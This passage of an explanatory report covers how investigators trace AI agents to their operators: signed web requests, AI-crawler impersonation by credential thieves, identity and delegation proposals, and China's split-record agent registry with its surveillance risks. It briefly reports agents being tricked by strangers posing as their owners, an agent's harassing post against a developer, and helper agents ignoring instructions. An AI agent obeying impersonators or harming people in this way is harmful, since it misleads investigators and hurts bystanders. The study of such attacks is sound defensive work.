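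Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant properly limited, because it concerned one user and gave text so specific that a false match was very unlikely. But she warns that later requests may be much broader, as happened when police began asking Google who had searched for certain words. Google eventually stopped storing Android users' location history because it received so many requests for it. OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly stop storing prompts, and zero retention already prevents storage for some customers.

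The affidavit for the ChatGPT warrant cited the US law on stored communications. Stanford CIS takes this as a sign that investigators believe the law covers prompts and responses. If courts agree, investigators will generally need a warrant to obtain that text.

Chocron and colleagues propose several safeguards. Only registered authorities could make requests, and each request would leave a record that others could audit. The vendor could refuse improper requests and would review each match before naming anyone or taking action. If an agent was misconfigured, the vendor could warn its operator without identifying the operator to the authority.

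These rules would stop a stalker from tracing strangers' agents, but they would do less to restrain a government that is a registered authority. The researchers would also allow companies to register, and a company might want to know who runs an agent that criticises its products. A stricter rule would require the authority to show what harm the agent had done before the vendor searched its logs, and would let the vendor release a name only if the matching session had caused that harm. An opposition website's readers would then be safe even if their accounts contained the code, as long as the vendor or a judge was willing to refuse the request.

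## Agent identifiers and registries: signed web requests and China's national system

Investigators need canaries because most agents carry no reliable identification. An agent identifier is a credential or registered name that ties an agent to a responsible party. An investigator could use it to look up that party instead of asking vendors to search their logs. Moltbook's owner claims were an informal kind of identifier. More formal schemes include signatures on web requests and a national system in China that links an agent to a verified person.

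### Names that anyone can type

A program gives its name to a website in a header called the user agent. Anthropic's web crawler, for example, uses the name ClaudeBot. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* explains that nothing in the request proves the name is true. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, the security firm saw requests under six AI crawler names, in almost equal numbers, from the same 824 addresses. The scanners sending them were looking for passwords and cloud access keys, and their ClaudeBot user agent matched Anthropic's character for character.

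GreyNoise could still tell that the names were false. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on those lists. One of the forged names, Google-Extended, doesn't belong to any crawler. Website owners write it in a settings file to keep their pages out of AI training, so all 263,849 visits under that name were fake.

Similar reports followed in October. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes this activity to a single actor. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than six million requests from clients that posed as AI crawlers while looking for private files.

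In a two-week study of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers, HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of the traffic using their names was fake. The chance that a particular visit is fake varies with what the visitor requests. A request for a password file almost certainly comes from an impostor, while a request for news articles is probably genuine.

Attackers also impersonate AI agents that act for customers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent in one October week. Every visit was a failed attempt to sign in, made by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. Cequence counted about two thirds as many visits from genuine agents across five industries that week.

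In September, a day after a large company launched a personal agent, a telecom carrier began to see new automated traffic labelled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser. When that browser was updated, the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but the automated traffic switched almost completely in 48 hours. That is good evidence that one organisation was managing all of the browsers.

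This case was unusual because the carrier probably knew more about the people than about the software. The agents signed in to customers' accounts and passed a second security check, so the carrier could see which customer each visit was for. A website that lets anyone read or post without an account would have had only the false browser name to identify the visitor.

### How a signed request works

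Checking a visitor's address works well for a crawler that always uses the same servers. It works less well for an agent on a rented cloud machine, which may share its address with strangers or change it every day. In 2025 engineers at the internet company Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, which lets a visitor prove who sent it with a digital signature, whatever address it uses. The process has four steps:

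1. The organisation that runs the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent visits another site, its software uses the private key to sign a short text containing that site's name, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request, along with the address of the website that holds the public key.
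3. The visited site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the site decides whether to admit the agent.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how a public key can check a signature without being able to make one. In this example, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the number 4, the sender calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16, the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. An impostor would have to work out the 7 from the 3 and the 33, which is easy with numbers this small but not with the hundreds of digits in a real key.

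The signed text contains the visited site's name, so a dishonest site can't reuse the signature to pose as the agent elsewhere. The expiry time limits how long someone who steals the signature could reuse it on the same site.

A saved signature is also better evidence than an ordinary server log, because a site owner could invent a log entry but could not produce a valid signature without the private key. The owner should save the public key as well, because the organisation may replace it later. However, the signature doesn't have to cover the page the agent requested or the text it posted, so it may prove only that the agent contacted the site at a certain time.

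### From a domain to a customer

A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key for a particular web domain, but it does not name a person. OpenAI began signing ChatGPT Agent's requests in 2025, and the signature identifies OpenAI regardless of which customer is using the agent.

Even so, the site's operator can tell from the first request which company to ask, with much more certainty than from analysing clicks. If the company also records which customer's session produced each signature, it could find the account by looking up the signature. Nobody would have to read other customers' prompts, and there should be no list of 200 false matches.

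A signature is much less useful when an individual signs for their own agent, because anyone can buy a domain, perhaps with a false name and a prepaid card. The signatures would help link visits made with the same key, but the investigator would still have to identify the buyer through the company that sold the domain.

Signing is also voluntary. A password thief can leave the signature out, and a site can't learn much from its absence until most honest agents sign. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 automated visits are malicious and none of the 50 is signed. If 10% of the honest visits are signed, about 5.5% of the unsigned visits are malicious, but that share rises to 84% if 99% of the honest visits are signed.

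If OpenAI had signed every request its agents sent, DseWiki's operator could have contacted the company in May and saved months of work. But the same agents probably also reached websites through urlquery.net, a scanning service that makes its own requests. A signature on an agent's request to urlquery.net would not have reached the final site, so the site's owner would have seen only the scanning service's visit.

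### Proposals to identify the agent and its user

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session or one agent. The company that deploys the system would issue the identifier. Someone dealing with the agent could use it to look up facts such as which system the agent is based on and whether it has been involved in incidents. More sensitive facts could be available only to people with a good reason to see them, such as investigators.

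Identifying the instance matters because one company's model may power millions of agents. A victim could report the agent that harassed them, and the company would know which session to examine. But the scheme relies on the company to keep accurate records and respond to reports, and no such company is involved when an operator runs an open-weight model at home.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues (2025), proposes also recording what the user has allowed the agent to do. The proposed system builds on the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons and uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third records the user's permission, including the permission's limits and expiry date. The site that receives the tokens can check that they belong together and that the request is within those limits.

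For instance, a user might issue a token that lets an agent spend up to $200 on train tickets this week. If the agent buys a $900 ticket, the token is good evidence that the user did not authorise the purchase. Most of the evidence discussed so far cannot show this. But a user in a hurry may grant permission for almost anything, and such a token would show little about what they wanted. A token for train tickets also would not show whether the user had privately told the agent to insult railway staff.

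Under this scheme, both the site and the user's identity provider could learn about the user. The provider could hide the user's name from sites by giving each one a different pseudonym, but the provider could still find the name.

He et al. describe commercial systems that tie every agent to a verified person or organisation and let the customer's staff monitor what it does. Other systems publish an agent's identity and reputation so that strangers can decide whether to trust it. The identity company Vouched donated a specification for this kind of system to an industry group in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. A bad reputation may warn people away from an agent, but it doesn't compensate anyone the agent has already harmed.

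### Standards, registration and labels

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 and set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. A separate proposal, the Agent Name Service, would give agents a directory like the one that turns website names into addresses. According to He and colleagues, it was still an Internet-Draft in July 2026, meaning a working document that its authors can change or abandon.

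In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that the initiative lists agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. These are subjects for future standards, and operators break no rule by ignoring them.

China has gone further. In June 2026 its standards agency announced seven documents on how agents should identify and communicate with each other, partly because agents were hard to trace. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes them as guiding documents, so they are recommendations. Wang and Xia (2026) reported for China's state broadcaster, in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, that organisers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes in important industries by the following month.

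Chinese policy on registration is more cautious than these announcements might suggest. In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines saying that China should "explore" a registration platform where people can look up an agent's developer, according to the translation in appsecadventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* adds that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will have to file information with the government, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. A hobbyist's coding agent would presumably count as low-risk.

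The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Its entries mostly describe products and the companies that supply them, so they would not show who was running a particular copy.

A duty to register an agent is different from a duty to label it. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems such as chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. An operator can meet either requirement without giving a name. MJ Rathbun's website already identified Rathbun as an AI, but that did not help Scott Shambaugh find the operator.

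### China's split record

He and colleagues describe a more ambitious Chinese system that they helped to build. It would let the authorities trace an agent to a verified person while hiding the person's name from every website the agent uses. It does this by splitting the link between person and agent across two government agencies.

| Organisation | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
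| Ministry of Public Security | The person's identity and a reference number | The person's agents |
| State Information Center, a government data institution | The same reference number, and the agents linked to it | The person's identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the national internet registry | Each agent's public address and key | The person's identity or reference number |
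| A website that requires proof of registration | Proof that an agent belongs to a verified person, with a record of each request | The person's identity or reference number |

A new user first proves their identity to the ministry's online service, which checks their face. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reports that people had downloaded the service's app more than 16 million times when it launched nationally in July 2025. The ministry gives the State Information Center only the reference number and confirmation that the person is real. Another organisation would receive a different number for the same person, so the two could not match their records by comparing numbers.

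The user then installs a small connector program and links an agent to their registration. The agent has its own private key, and the State Information Center issues a certificate for the matching public key. When a website requires proof, the connector uses the certificate to produce it. The website keeps the proof as a record of which agent made the request. Companies can also register, but a business registry, rather than the ministry, confirms their identity.

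Suppose a registered agent sells somebody forged concert tickets through a website that requires this proof. The trace would go as follows:

1. The buyer reports the sale, and an investigating authority obtains the website's record, which identifies the agent.
2. The authority orders the State Information Center to provide the reference number for that agent.
3. It orders the Ministry of Public Security to provide the name that goes with the number.

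Two orders would then replace much of the usual trail through platforms, hosting companies and banks, and would produce a definite name instead of a probability. But the name would be that of whoever registered the agent, and the record would not show whether that person told it to forge the tickets.

It may also be unclear which agent acted, because an agent can start helper agents that share its connector and key. The record would show an investigator that one agent in the group sold the tickets, but not which one. This might matter a great deal in court if the owner had written careful instructions for the main agent and a helper had ignored them.

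Anything the agent does outside the system leaves no such record. Registering Rathbun this way would have made its attack on Shambaugh traceable only if GitHub had required proof before accepting the post. He and colleagues accept that investigators would need ordinary evidence in such cases.

#### Whether the system launched

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that it did. They also promised to publish figures after the launch, including how often the authorities used the tracing process, but these do not seem to have appeared. They set no deadline, and some of the figures may be government data that they cannot release.

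Other Chinese projects are easy to confuse with this one. In October, CNNIC and the cloud company Alibaba Cloud announced a platform that gives agents a "digital passport". It combines a domain name, security certificates and a tamper-resistant log of registrations, and it was already available on Alibaba Cloud's website, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). CNNIC is involved in both projects, but the announcement doesn't mention the two agencies or split records. The Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that a state research academy has opened a third identity network.

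An investigator in China may therefore have to find out which registry issued an agent's identifier before asking anyone for a name. Having several registries also makes it harder for a website to require agents to use a particular one.

### Agents that never register

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that people who plan to do harm will not register. According to He and colleagues, registration in their system is voluntary, and Chinese law did not require it when they wrote. BOSSAI's operator, who ran his own models on rented servers, would have had no reason to sign up.

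Supporters can reply that websites don't need every agent to register, because they can require proof only for actions where an impostor could do serious damage. In the sample that Pogorelec describes, 85% of agent visits involved only reading pages or comparing products, while about one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A shop could leave its pages open to everyone and ask for proof at the checkout.

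This is a good defense against fraud, but not against harassment or hacking. A harasser needs only one platform that accepts unregistered agents, and a hacker gets in without permission. An agent that can pass as a person could also use an ordinary account, as the telecom carrier's visitors did.

Tracing can also fail across borders. He et al. point out that no agreement lets one country's agent identities work in another. They argue that a country with independent courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the request meets the receiving country's legal standards. A European victim of an agent registered in China might therefore know that a verified person was responsible but have no practical way to learn that person's name.

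### Stolen keys and tricked agents

A stolen identifier can also lead to the wrong person, just as a stolen API key does. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that criminals sell a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys for AI services.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, a researcher known as hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, a single operator posing as different AI crawlers stole 53 of them and tried to use them to run a language model within ten seconds of each theft. The operator also looked for files where developers keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The decoys recorded the operator's IP addresses, but these belonged to rented machines at Google Cloud.

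The owner of a stolen key can cancel it. In the system He and colleagues describe, websites check an agent's certificate at every request that requires proof, so a cancellation takes effect at the next such request. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the owner first has to notice the theft and a thief may need only a few seconds.

He and colleagues go too far in claiming that nobody can frame an innocent person. They argue that an attacker could not forge the link between that person and an agent, but a thief who copies the agent's private key doesn't need to, since the signatures will be genuine. The system has some protection against tampering during registration, though their analysis excludes attacks on the owner's computer.

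A stranger may be able to misuse a registered agent without having its key. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents were vulnerable to people posing as someone else. If a stranger persuades a registered agent that they are its owner, the agent will sign whatever it does next, and the record will identify the real owner. Investigators should therefore treat a valid signature as strong evidence of which key an agent used, and look for separate evidence of who was instructing it.

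### Front men

Someone who wants to stay hidden can pay another person to register. The trace would then work as designed but lead to the wrong person, such as a student who once sold a face scan for a little money. He et al. expect this to happen because other real-name systems have led to a trade in verified accounts.

Their design makes front men cheap to use because it checks a person's identity only once and then lets that person link any number of agents. If a front man charges $200 and the buyer links 1,000 agents, each verified agent costs 20 cents. Requiring a new face scan for each agent would raise the price considerably, but it would also inconvenience honest users who run several agents.

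A stand-in is still a better lead than an anonymous account. Police can ask the stand-in who paid them and how, and the payment may lead to the buyer. The State Information Center can also block every agent linked to the stand-in's reference number at once, so the buyer would lose all 1,000 agents. Neither remedy helps much if the stand-in lives abroad, was threatened, or never knew that somebody had used their identity.

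### Surveillance

The split record protects people from businesses. When Moltbook exposed its database, anyone who found it could connect agents with their owners' email addresses. In China's system, the State Information Center holds the agents' records without names and the ministry's service holds the names, so a thief would have to break into both to connect them. If each had a 5% chance of a breach in a given year and the breaches were independent, the chance of both being breached that year would be 0.25%.

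That calculation does not apply to the Chinese state, which, as He and colleagues say, can order both agencies to hand over their halves. No technical barrier stops an improper request, the system does not notify the person concerned, and no outside body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse.

The separation may be weaker still in ordinary criminal cases, because China's police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, which also holds the names. If the police obtain a reference number from the State Information Center, their own ministry can match it to a name, so the second order could be little more than an internal request.

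Even without knowing an owner's name, the State Information Center can see that a group of agents belongs to the same person, and it is technically able to block them all. Under the current procedure, it may block them only when an authorised government agency asks. It has not been settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

Another design would use cryptography to divide the power to identify someone among several parties. If three of five parties had to cooperate, for instance, no two could produce a name, even under orders. He and colleagues concede that this would prevent abuse better than their own design, but object that it would be hard to run on a national scale and that the state would probably appoint all the parties anyway. This is a fair point about China, but a country with independent courts and regulators could choose parties that don't answer to the same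 people.

A third option is for users to hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as in the EU's planned digital identity wallet. This protects people from the state as well as from businesses, but it does little to help a victim, since an operator who has caused harm will choose to reveal nothing.

He and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs is acceptable only where the courts credibly limit the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China meets that condition. Several of them work for the institutions that run the system, and the lead author's company has a stake in it, so outsiders should decide. Chinese courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership, so it is hard to see how they could reliably stop a trace the party wanted.

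An operator who criticises the government would therefore be safer with an unregistered agent. Operators can avoid registering while it remains voluntary, but this would become harder if the main platforms began to require it. He and colleagues accept that their analysis would have to change if the law made registration compulsory.

### The burden on small developers

Large vendors can sign requests for millions of customers at little extra cost. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home would need to own a domain, publish a key, protect the matching private key and replace it if it were stolen. If popular websites began to admit only signed or registered agents, many hobbyists would probably switch to a large company's product, and the big vendors would then hold more of the records about what people do with their agents.

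Better software could remove much of this work. OpenClaw or a hosting company could create the keys and sign requests automatically, as hosting companies already do with encryption for small websites. Rules can also depend on risk, as the Chinese guidelines propose, so that a student whose agent fixes spelling mistakes doesn't face the same checks as a hospital.

Identity checks are harder to automate. The Chinese system depends on a face scan, and He and colleagues acknowledge that face recognition works less well for some groups than for others. Anyone the scan wrongly rejects could not register an agent, and it is unclear how they could challenge the result.

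The two complaints about registration also conflict. Checking each person only once spares a small developer from repeating the process for every new agent, but it also lets a front man register a thousand of them. A limit on agents per person might be a reasonable compromise, since few hobbyists need more than a handful and a business could apply for more.
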